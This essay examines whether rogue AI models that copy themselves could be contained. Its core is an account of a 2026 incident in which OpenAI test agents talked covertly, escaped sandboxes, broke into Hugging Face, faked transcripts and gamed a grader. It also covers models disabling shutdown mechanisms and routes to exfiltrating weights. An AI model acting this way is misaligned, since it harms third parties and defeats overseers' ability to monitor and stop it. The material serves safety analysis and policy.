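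In a minority of successful runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent worked out that Qwen's weights were on a public website and downloaded them from there instead of copying them from the first machine. An upload limit can't stop this, because the first machine doesn't send any weights. The method works only for a model whose developer has already published the weights.

Palisade's experiment went further than the best-known earlier tests. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, who had begun such tests in 2024, reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of trials. They had given it access to a second machine, so it didn't have to break in. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, covered a wider range of skills, including getting money and compute, but tested each skill separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, it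 had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

In all these tests, researchers told the model to copy itself or to practice part of the process. Evidence on whether a model would do so unasked depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took staged opportunities to copy out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, although models' success rate on its copying tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

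Anthropic and OpenAI now give this ability less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic dropped it in 2026 from the list of abilities that require stronger safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays releases.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI agents acting outside their sandboxes began as a test at OpenAI, which in July 2026 was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to talk to the others. But they shared a service for installing software packages, and some used it to leave each other notes.

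The agents then gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves the first note asking others for a missing file |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the package service |
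| July 4–6 | Heavy use by agents crashes the service, and OpenAI rebuilds it, wiping the notes |
| July 8 | Agents get online again and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and says so publicly |
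| July 23 | OpenAI's staff report the model family shut down, with its weights locked away |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds one more version of the model still running and shuts it down |

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. These agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack, and about 95% of those were instances of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nearly all the others were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public but was running without its usual safeguards.

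The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. Agents soon worked out the hidden strings another way. But they believed a grader would also check how they had obtained the strings, and they hoped to find information about the grader at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and received full marks.

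Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought about warning a human and found three to six, none of which gave a warning. That is discouraging for plans to have AIs watch one another, although OpenAI hadn't asked these agents to do so.

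The agents also showed little concern for their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs, because the results might help the others cheat. One of the first agents on the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer later directed hundreds of agents. The agents on the board behaved more like Agent-4 in AI 2027, whose individual copies don't mind being switched off, than like a single program trying to save itself.

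Outside OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On the servers, they left small programs that regularly fetched new instructions. They also used a machine that another company's customer had rented from the cloud provider Modal. None of this required moving the model, which kept running at OpenAI.

The agents therefore had a great deal of compute that they didn't have to find or pay for. OpenAI doesn't publish the research model's size, but the model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. If it needed only as much hardware as Kimi K3 did at Hyperstack, 700 agents working at once would have required 480 H100s. Renting those at $3 an hour each would cost about $35,000 a day.

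They also depended on OpenAI to keep running. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and all the main coordinators of the attack were gone by that morning. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect a process outside the agents' control ended the runs. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

The incident is uncertain evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, because OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and scaffold that its customers get, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. But companies will keep testing new models without all their safeguards, and so will keep creating the conditions in which the incident happened.

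Anthropic has had similar incidents. According to one of its researchers, agents in sandboxes used for training gained extra privileges and internet access but didn't break into other parts of the company.

### Eleven days to notice, ten more to finish

OpenAI's alert on July 19 came eleven days after the agents got back online and six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. It was about a different attack, in which agents were taking over part of OpenAI's own research systems. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion there had affected OpenAI's data.

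People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem earlier. One team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 5 investigators found that someone had gained administrator access to the package service. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders who handled that response did not understand that agents were communicating with one another.

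OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning to tests like this one. It calculates that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the calculation after it knew what to look for.

OpenAI moved quickly once it recognised what was happening. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. Within the first hours of July 20, they had removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and closed the 311 storage areas used for messages. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself.

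The version that turned up on July 29 was a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and it had been handling little traffic. OpenAI had been searching urgently for every running copy of the dangerous model but missed this one for six days. OpenAI gives no indication that any agent had hidden it.

### Had the weights left?

People outside OpenAI asked for details as soon as it admitted its part in the attack. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives wanted to know, among other things, how the model had justified its actions to itself. At a press event, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman avoided questions because the investigation was ongoing. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called for the release of the attack's details so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

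The post *but have the weights left the server* made the more specific demand for proof that no copy was running elsewhere and complained that nobody else had asked for it.

In a July 28 update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had since deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. In the technical report, it added that it had moved the model's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and begun changing their encryption keys. It did not say in the report whether any agent had reached or copied the weights.

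The outside investigation doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the extent of the security breach was out of scope, and the period they examined ended on July 13, six days before agents gained their deepest known access to OpenAI's systems. By July 19, the agents had administrator control of a research cluster and had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. No outsider has published an investigation of that day.

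There are still good reasons to think that the weights stayed where they were:

- **The wrong machines.** OpenAI describes the cluster as one that supported its virtual machines, where agents carry out their actions. In a standard setup, the weights are on separate inference servers.
- **Small files.** The largest single file that OpenAI mentions in its account of the theft was 731 MB, and the agents brought it into OpenAI instead of sending it out. A 5 TB file like Tern's would be almost 7,000 times as large.
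- **Little time.** On July 19 about three hours passed between the theft of cloud credentials and the start of the shutdown. Sending 5 TB in that time would take more than 460 MB per second.
- **Other goals.** Wijk and colleagues sorted the reasons that 100 agents had for joining the attack. Nearly all wanted information about the grader, and none of the seven categories involved the agents' own weights.

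The transcripts are somewhat suspect, because at least 96 agents made theirs show a command or result that differed from what had happened. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, meant to fool the grader, and easy to spot. But they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. It is very likely that no copy got out. OpenAI could make that more certain by publishing what its records show about traffic from the servers that held the weights.

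### Agents that ran without permission

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026, judged that AI companies' agents could start small rogue deployments but not very robust ones. The report came out two months before the July attack, which is a partial test of that judgment.

It is only partial because OpenAI had started these agents itself. Like OpenBrain with Agent-4, OpenAI knew that the agents were running but not what they were really working on.

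The first half of METR's judgment now looks cautious. Hundreds of agents organised themselves for days without permission, assigned tasks, shared tools and eventually signed their messages with cryptographic keys to prevent impersonation. Hjalmar Wijk, Ryan Greenblatt and METR's Ajeya Cotra investigated the incident and concluded that the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. An estimate based on what one agent can do may therefore be too low for a company that runs thousands.

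The evidence on the second half is mixed. The agents' activity continued after OpenAI's first repair in early July, although none of the agents seems to have planned for that. OpenAI wiped the message board, and new agents built another within two days. They were instances of a model that had been in training while the old board existed, and OpenAI found that the training had rewarded similar behavior. On July 19, agents based on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. An agent could therefore help later ones after it had ended, through its notes or through what training had reinforced.

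But these agents hadn't faced an opponent who knew about them. After the alert on July 19, OpenAI could stop the tests, block new ones and take the model out of use. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators describe agents trying to prevent this. The incident supports METR's view that such a group would not be robust, at least for agents that are pursuing a test score and have made no plans to stay in operation.

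### Which stories fit

Palisade's results fit George Hotz's coffee-shop virus best. His story uses Qwen 3.6 27B, the same model that crossed three continents in Palisade's experiment. But the model needed a data-center chip on every machine in the experiment, whereas Hotz's virus spreads through ordinary laptops.

| Evidence | Stories it supports | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models copy themselves between test servers | Hotz's virus, and the first steps of rogue replication | Spreading through well-defended machines and earning enough to pay for chips |
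| Agents attack another company while running at OpenAI | AI 2027's Agent-4, and U3 before its copies leave | A lasting plan to gain power, or control over what the staff see |
| Later agents use notes and keys that earlier ones left behind | An agent whose scaffold leaves without its weights | A scaffold that keeps running outside and pays for its own inference |
| Nobody has reported a frontier model copying out its weights | None of the stories in which a giant model leaves | The departure itself, and a second home with enough chips |

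The July incident also has much in common with the opening of Gwern's story about Clippy. Both begin with an automated experiment whose overseers miss the early signs. Clippy copies its weights to the first server it controls, while OpenAI's agents controlled dozens of servers and, as far as anyone has reported, used them to look for clues about a test.

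## Does needing data-center hardware make a rogue AI easier to contain?

An AI that needs a server full of costly chips can run on far fewer machines than a worm that runs on anything. For this reason, Goedecke considers current frontier models too large to survive in the wild. The owner of the chips would want them back and could easily stop the AI, since whoever runs the machines can close the account or turn off the power.

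Another reason for optimism, which Jan Leike gave in 2023, is that an escaped model would become outdated as its developer trained better ones. To keep up, the escaped copy would need many chips and world-class skill in machine learning. If it had that skill, the copy still at the developer would have it too, along with far more chips. The escaped copy could try to improve itself with further training, but it would face the same unsolved problem as its developer, which is how to ensure that a new model pursues its maker's goals. Leike expected it to do something less ambitious, such as committing crimes to pay its cloud bills.

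If a developer trains its next model in three months on 100,000 H100-equivalents, a rogue population with METR's figure of 10,000 would need two and a half years for the same training run. At $3 per H100 per hour, the rent would come to about $660 million, and the population would earn nothing from those chips during the run. Open-weight models would overtake the escaped model long before the run finished.

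But a stale model can still do harm. A fraud that works today will keep working unless somebody uses a better model to stop it. Leike also thought that criminals might steal the escaped model again, because it might not guard itself well. Only the weights go stale, so an agent could replace them with a newer open-weight model and keep its scaffold and notes, if it were willing to become a different model.

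Leike's forecast also depends on developers continuing to improve their models. A commenter on *but have the weights left the server* expected rogue AIs to be a nuisance like computer viruses, since AIs in the labs would improve faster. But the commenter feared that rogue AIs could make it impossible to pause AI development. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues that companies should probably slow down now. If they did, an escaped copy would fall behind newer models more slowly, and governments would have to look for it while enforcing the slowdown.

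### Reasons for doubt

The website If Anyone Builds It argues that containment would be hard partly because data centers earn money, which makes their owners reluctant to turn them off. AI companies have already seen models plan to steal their own weights, and according to the website they dismissed each case by calling the model too incompetent or the test too contrived. Calling the test contrived was fair for Claude 3 Opus, which hardly ever tried to copy out its weights without special training. The website also argues, without relying on such tests, that a smart AI would hide its intentions until it could get out, so nobody would start looking until it was already running elsewhere.

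Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, is also doubtful. In *All Compute Is Food*, an interview with Cognitive Revolution, he discusses how hard it would be for an AI to spread across different kinds of machine, from personal laptops to the largest cloud companies' data centers. Defenders may have a technical advantage because they have more compute or get the best models first, but an AI could still trick the people who run the machines. Ladish likes several technical solutions, including controls on compute, but the only measure he really trusts is an international agreement not to let AIs improve themselves at runaway speed until people know much better how to control AIs' goals.

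The disagreement is easier to judge in parts. The need for data-center hardware contains a rogue AI if five things are true:

1. Few places can host it, and somebody knows where they are.
2. Its use of them is visible.
3. Somebody has the authority to stop it.
4. That person acts in time.
5. The need for such hardware stays high.

Like rogue replication, containment can fail at any step. If the five conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time.

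### How many places could host it?

Goedecke is right that few data centers could host a frontier model, but one data center can hold many copies. Outside the five largest owners, the world had about 5.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 32 H100s per copy, that hardware could hold about 180,000 copies of Kimi K3. Tern's 24 B300s are equivalent to about 60 H100s, so the same hardware could hold about 97,000 copies of Tern.

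These are upper limits, because many of the chips are the wrong kind or poorly connected. The limits have also probably more than doubled since then, if the stock of chips grew as fast in 2026 as in 2025. Even so, a worm that runs on any personal computer could run on more than a billion machines, thousands of times as many.

Nobody has a complete list of who owns the remaining chips or where they are. Location tracking could help. In a typical proposal, each chip contains a secret key that never leaves it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A cheat can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer. The Chip Security Act, which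 American lawmakers introduced in 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips, mainly to catch smuggling to China.

Tracking shows the authorities where a chip is but not what it is running, so a rogue AI on a properly registered server in Virginia would pass every check. Tracking would be more useful against the hidden clusters METR describes, because investigators could start with any chip that stopped responding. But it works only on chips with the right hardware or software, and American rules wouldn't cover Chinese chips such as the Huawei chip that MiniMax designed M4 for.

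### Would anyone notice?

People notice missing hardware most easily when they want to use it themselves. If Tern took over 24 B300s at a university, researchers would soon complain that their jobs weren't running. If it rented the same chips, it would look to the cloud company like one of many customers running a large language model and paying on time.

AI companies can miss misuse of their own chips for the same reason. After the July attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic checked whether its models had ever got out unnoticed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, it found that several Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and broken into three organizations, starting as early as April. One model had tried to access money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a software repository. The models were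 presumably running on chips Anthropic had assigned to them, so there was no missing capacity to notice.

Small amounts of extra compute are even easier to overlook, because the charges a rogue model ran up would look much like a careless engineer's. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a test from METR's 2026 report in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, on a problem. The GPT-3.5 account had run out of credit. Opus 4.6 noted that the scorer would check only its output, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. Wiblin thinks limits like this are the main reason a model in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment, since extra compute makes it more likely to finish its task.

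Governments could require cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks do. The US Commerce Department proposed such rules in January 2024, under which American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained very large AI models. The reporting rule wouldn't have covered an escaped model that only kept itself running, because it wouldn't train anything large. Identity checks would be a bigger obstacle, although some companies have rented out several eight-H100 servers at a time without asking who the customer was. An AI could also hire people with genuine identity documents to found startups and sign the contracts.

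The checks would do more to limit a rogue AI's growth than to stop it from running a single copy. To rent 10,000 H100s through 100 front companies, it would have to explain why each company was spending $2.6 million a year on 100 chips. Each company would also need a bank account and a person willing to answer questions. One front company renting the 32 H100s needed for a copy of K3 would spend about $840,000 a year, as many real startups do.

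### Who could order a shutdown?

A cloud company can usually close an account that breaks its terms, and a developer can stop its own models. It is less clear whether a government can force them to. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. The government succeeded, but it was dealing with an American company that controlled every copy.

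On July 23, 2026, Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill that would give the government a more direct power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users and shut it down entirely. It would also have to report incidents within 15 days of learning about them.

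After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of these steps, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model's weights, so a shutdown under the bill would be reversible.

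Under the bill, incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and a model hiding its actions from its monitors or interfering with a shutdown. They also include a model gaining access to its own weights without permission, which could let the government step in before a copy got out.

However, incidents during structured testing don't count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began in a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have applied, and the government could reply that breaking into another company is no longer a test. The bill's wording allows either reading. The Frontier Act, a rival bill from the same month, would let the government suspend even the internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic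 risk".

The Kill Switch Act has a larger gap once a copy has escaped. Calder could be able to shut down every Tern on its own servers and still be unable to stop one on a rented server. The bill covers companies that sell access to a large model, not those that only rent out machines, so Homeland Security might have nobody it could order to shut the copy down.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also worries that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* adds that a clever model could resist by copying itself, hiding its motives or disabling the switch, and that models have already tried all three. These are better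 arguments against relying on the bill than against having an off switch. In July, OpenAI stopped its agents once it knew about them, and the bill would require other large companies to be able to do the same.

On November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as chair of their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January. If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

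### Could they act in time?

Before anyone can shut down a rogue AI, they have to realize that an AI is responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack. They didn't know who was behind it until RAND told them, after about a week of game time, that it was uncontrolled AI agents. RAND chose that delay when it designed the exercise, so it doesn't show how long people would actually take to find out. But in the real attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until nine days after it began.

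How fast an AI could spread depends on how much hardware each copy needs. After its tests of self-copying models, Palisade built a simulator that assumes an agent can hack real computers as easily as the test machines and never runs out of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Claude Opus made 13,000 copies in 12 hours in this simulation, which Palisade calls an upper limit. To make that many copies of K3, at 32 H100s each, an agent would have to break into computers with a total of 416,000 H100s in half a day. That is about 2% of all the AI compute that companies had sold by the end of 2025.

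The size of the file would also slow the spread. At 1 gigabit per second, K3's 1.56 TB takes about three and a half hours to send. If every copy sent the file to one new host at a time, there would be eight copies after 12 hours instead of 13,000. The spread would be faster if the weights were on a public website, because many machines could download them at once. Otherwise, defenders would have days to respond to a large model, while they might have only hours for a small one.

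They may need those days if the AI resists. OpenAI's agents made no known attempt to stop the company from shutting them down. In other experiments by Palisade, models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. According to Cognitive Revolution, Ladish attributes this to a strong drive to finish tasks, not a drive to survive.

Christiano and Wiblin say the July attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. An AI with that view of humans and that ambition would probably use its first week to make itself harder to remove.

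### If the AI has already spread

In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. He assumed the AI could survive without people to maintain its machines, which no AI can do today. He also left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center. His three options are for cases where nobody knows which machines to switch off, or there are too many to switch off.

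The most violent way to contain a rogue AI is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The electromagnetic pulse can produce 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna, enough to ruin small components. But each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A metal-sided building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold, so the chips in a data center might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and strike back.

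Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI's copies to spread and coordinate, but it can't be shut down from a single point. The United States has the most influence over the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organizations that run the system's root servers are headquartered there. Even if the root servers were shut down, stored copies of their records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

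The government could also try to make the largest network companies stop announcing routes for traffic, but most of those companies are probably foreign. Physically disconnecting the 10 or 20 biggest exchange points and some key undersea cables would disrupt most traffic but not stop it all. The damage to banking, public safety and other services would be enormous, and people would have to hunt for the AI without the internet.

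The effect of cutting a rogue AI's internet access would depend on its hardware. A copy inside one data center could keep running, although it couldn't earn money or spread. A copy split across twenty home computers would stop at once, because it needs the internet to generate every token.

Vermeer's third option is to release other software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power it needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete it. The need for hardware helps the defenders, because they could give their hunter whole data centers while the rogue AI would have to find chips wherever it could. But a strictly controlled hunter might be too weak to win, and giving it more freedom could create a second rogue AI. Clark, in *Import AI 436*, suspects that both kinds of program would require an aligned superintelligence, and concludes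 that humanity should currently expect to lose this fight.

Vermeer considers the software option somewhat more likely to work than the other two, but still very speculative. He recommends that countries plan together before a crisis, and above all that they prevent one. He adds that if the authorities can identify specific targets, cutting the power to a group of data centers would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. They are much more likely to have that option if the AI needs data centers, which may be the best reason to think its hardware matters.

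### Does the need for hardware last?

A frontier model will probably need data-center chips for years, but any particular ability needs less hardware over time. If a frontier model learned to do something dangerous in December 2026, a model on a home computer might be able to do it by the end of 2027, assuming small models trail the frontier by their usual lag. The need for hardware therefore gives defenders time to fix software flaws and prepare for each new ability before it can run on home computers.

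Computer owners don't always install available security fixes. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 exploited a flaw in Windows that many owners had not patched, though a fix had been available for months. A reader brings up this example in the comments on *AI Worm* (2026), a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier about research on a worm that uses AI. According to the research, the worm is fully decentralized, so defenders can't interrupt its spread by taking one central server offline.

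*The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026) argues that any regulation of AI would have to be global, which Schneier finds hard to imagine in today's world. He therefore wants the best AI to work for the defense, and asks the US government to make clear that it won't ban models with advanced hacking skills. Defenders could then use a frontier model to look for flaws before attackers had one as good. But more companies would also be running such models, which would give a rogue copy more places to blend in.

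### How the answer differs by case

| Condition | Copy on rented servers | Stolen copy held by a state | Hidden run at its developer | Small model on home computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few and known hosts | A few large ones, many small ones | Probably few, perhaps secret | Yes | No |
| Visible use | Yes, but it looks like any customer's | Mainly to the state itself | Only if somebody checks what every copy is doing | Only to attentive owners |
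| Authority to stop it | The cloud company | The state | The developer | Each owner separately |
| Action in time | Likely, once somebody identifies it | Unlikely, since the state wants it running | Likely, if the developer finds it early | Unlikely on every machine |
| Lasting need for hardware | Yes for the frontier, less for older abilities | Yes, but the state supplies it | Yes, but the developer supplies it | No |

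**A copy on rented servers** is easier to keep small than to eliminate. Suppose it uses the 100 front companies with 100 H100s each, and the authorities have a 95% chance of finding each company. On average they would miss five, which together could still run 15 copies of K3. They would have only about a 0.6% chance of finding all 100. They could keep the AI much too small to train a competitive successor, but could rarely be sure that it was gone. It could grow back if it could still earn money and open new accounts.

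Foreign intelligence agencies may be able to find the data center where a state runs a stolen copy of a model, but their governments can't simply ask the state to turn it off. They could threaten sanctions, sabotage the site, or attack it and risk a war between great powers, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists among the ways AI could lead to catastrophe. The state has its own reasons to keep the model under control, and it can do so because it controls the chips and the power supply. Someone who mainly fears the AI may count that as containment, but someone who mainly fears the state may not.

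A hidden run is the easiest to stop, provided somebody finds it before the company depends on it. To find one, Calder would have to match every running copy of Tern to a task a person had approved, then check that the copy was working on that task.

Hardware requirements do almost nothing to contain **a small model on home computers**, since millions of people own a machine that could run it. It is also less capable than larger models. Cleaning up after it would be like cleaning up after an ordinary worm, but harder. Police have often stopped networks of hijacked computers by seizing the servers that sent them orders, but a worm with a model on every machine doesn't need such servers because it can make its own decisions.
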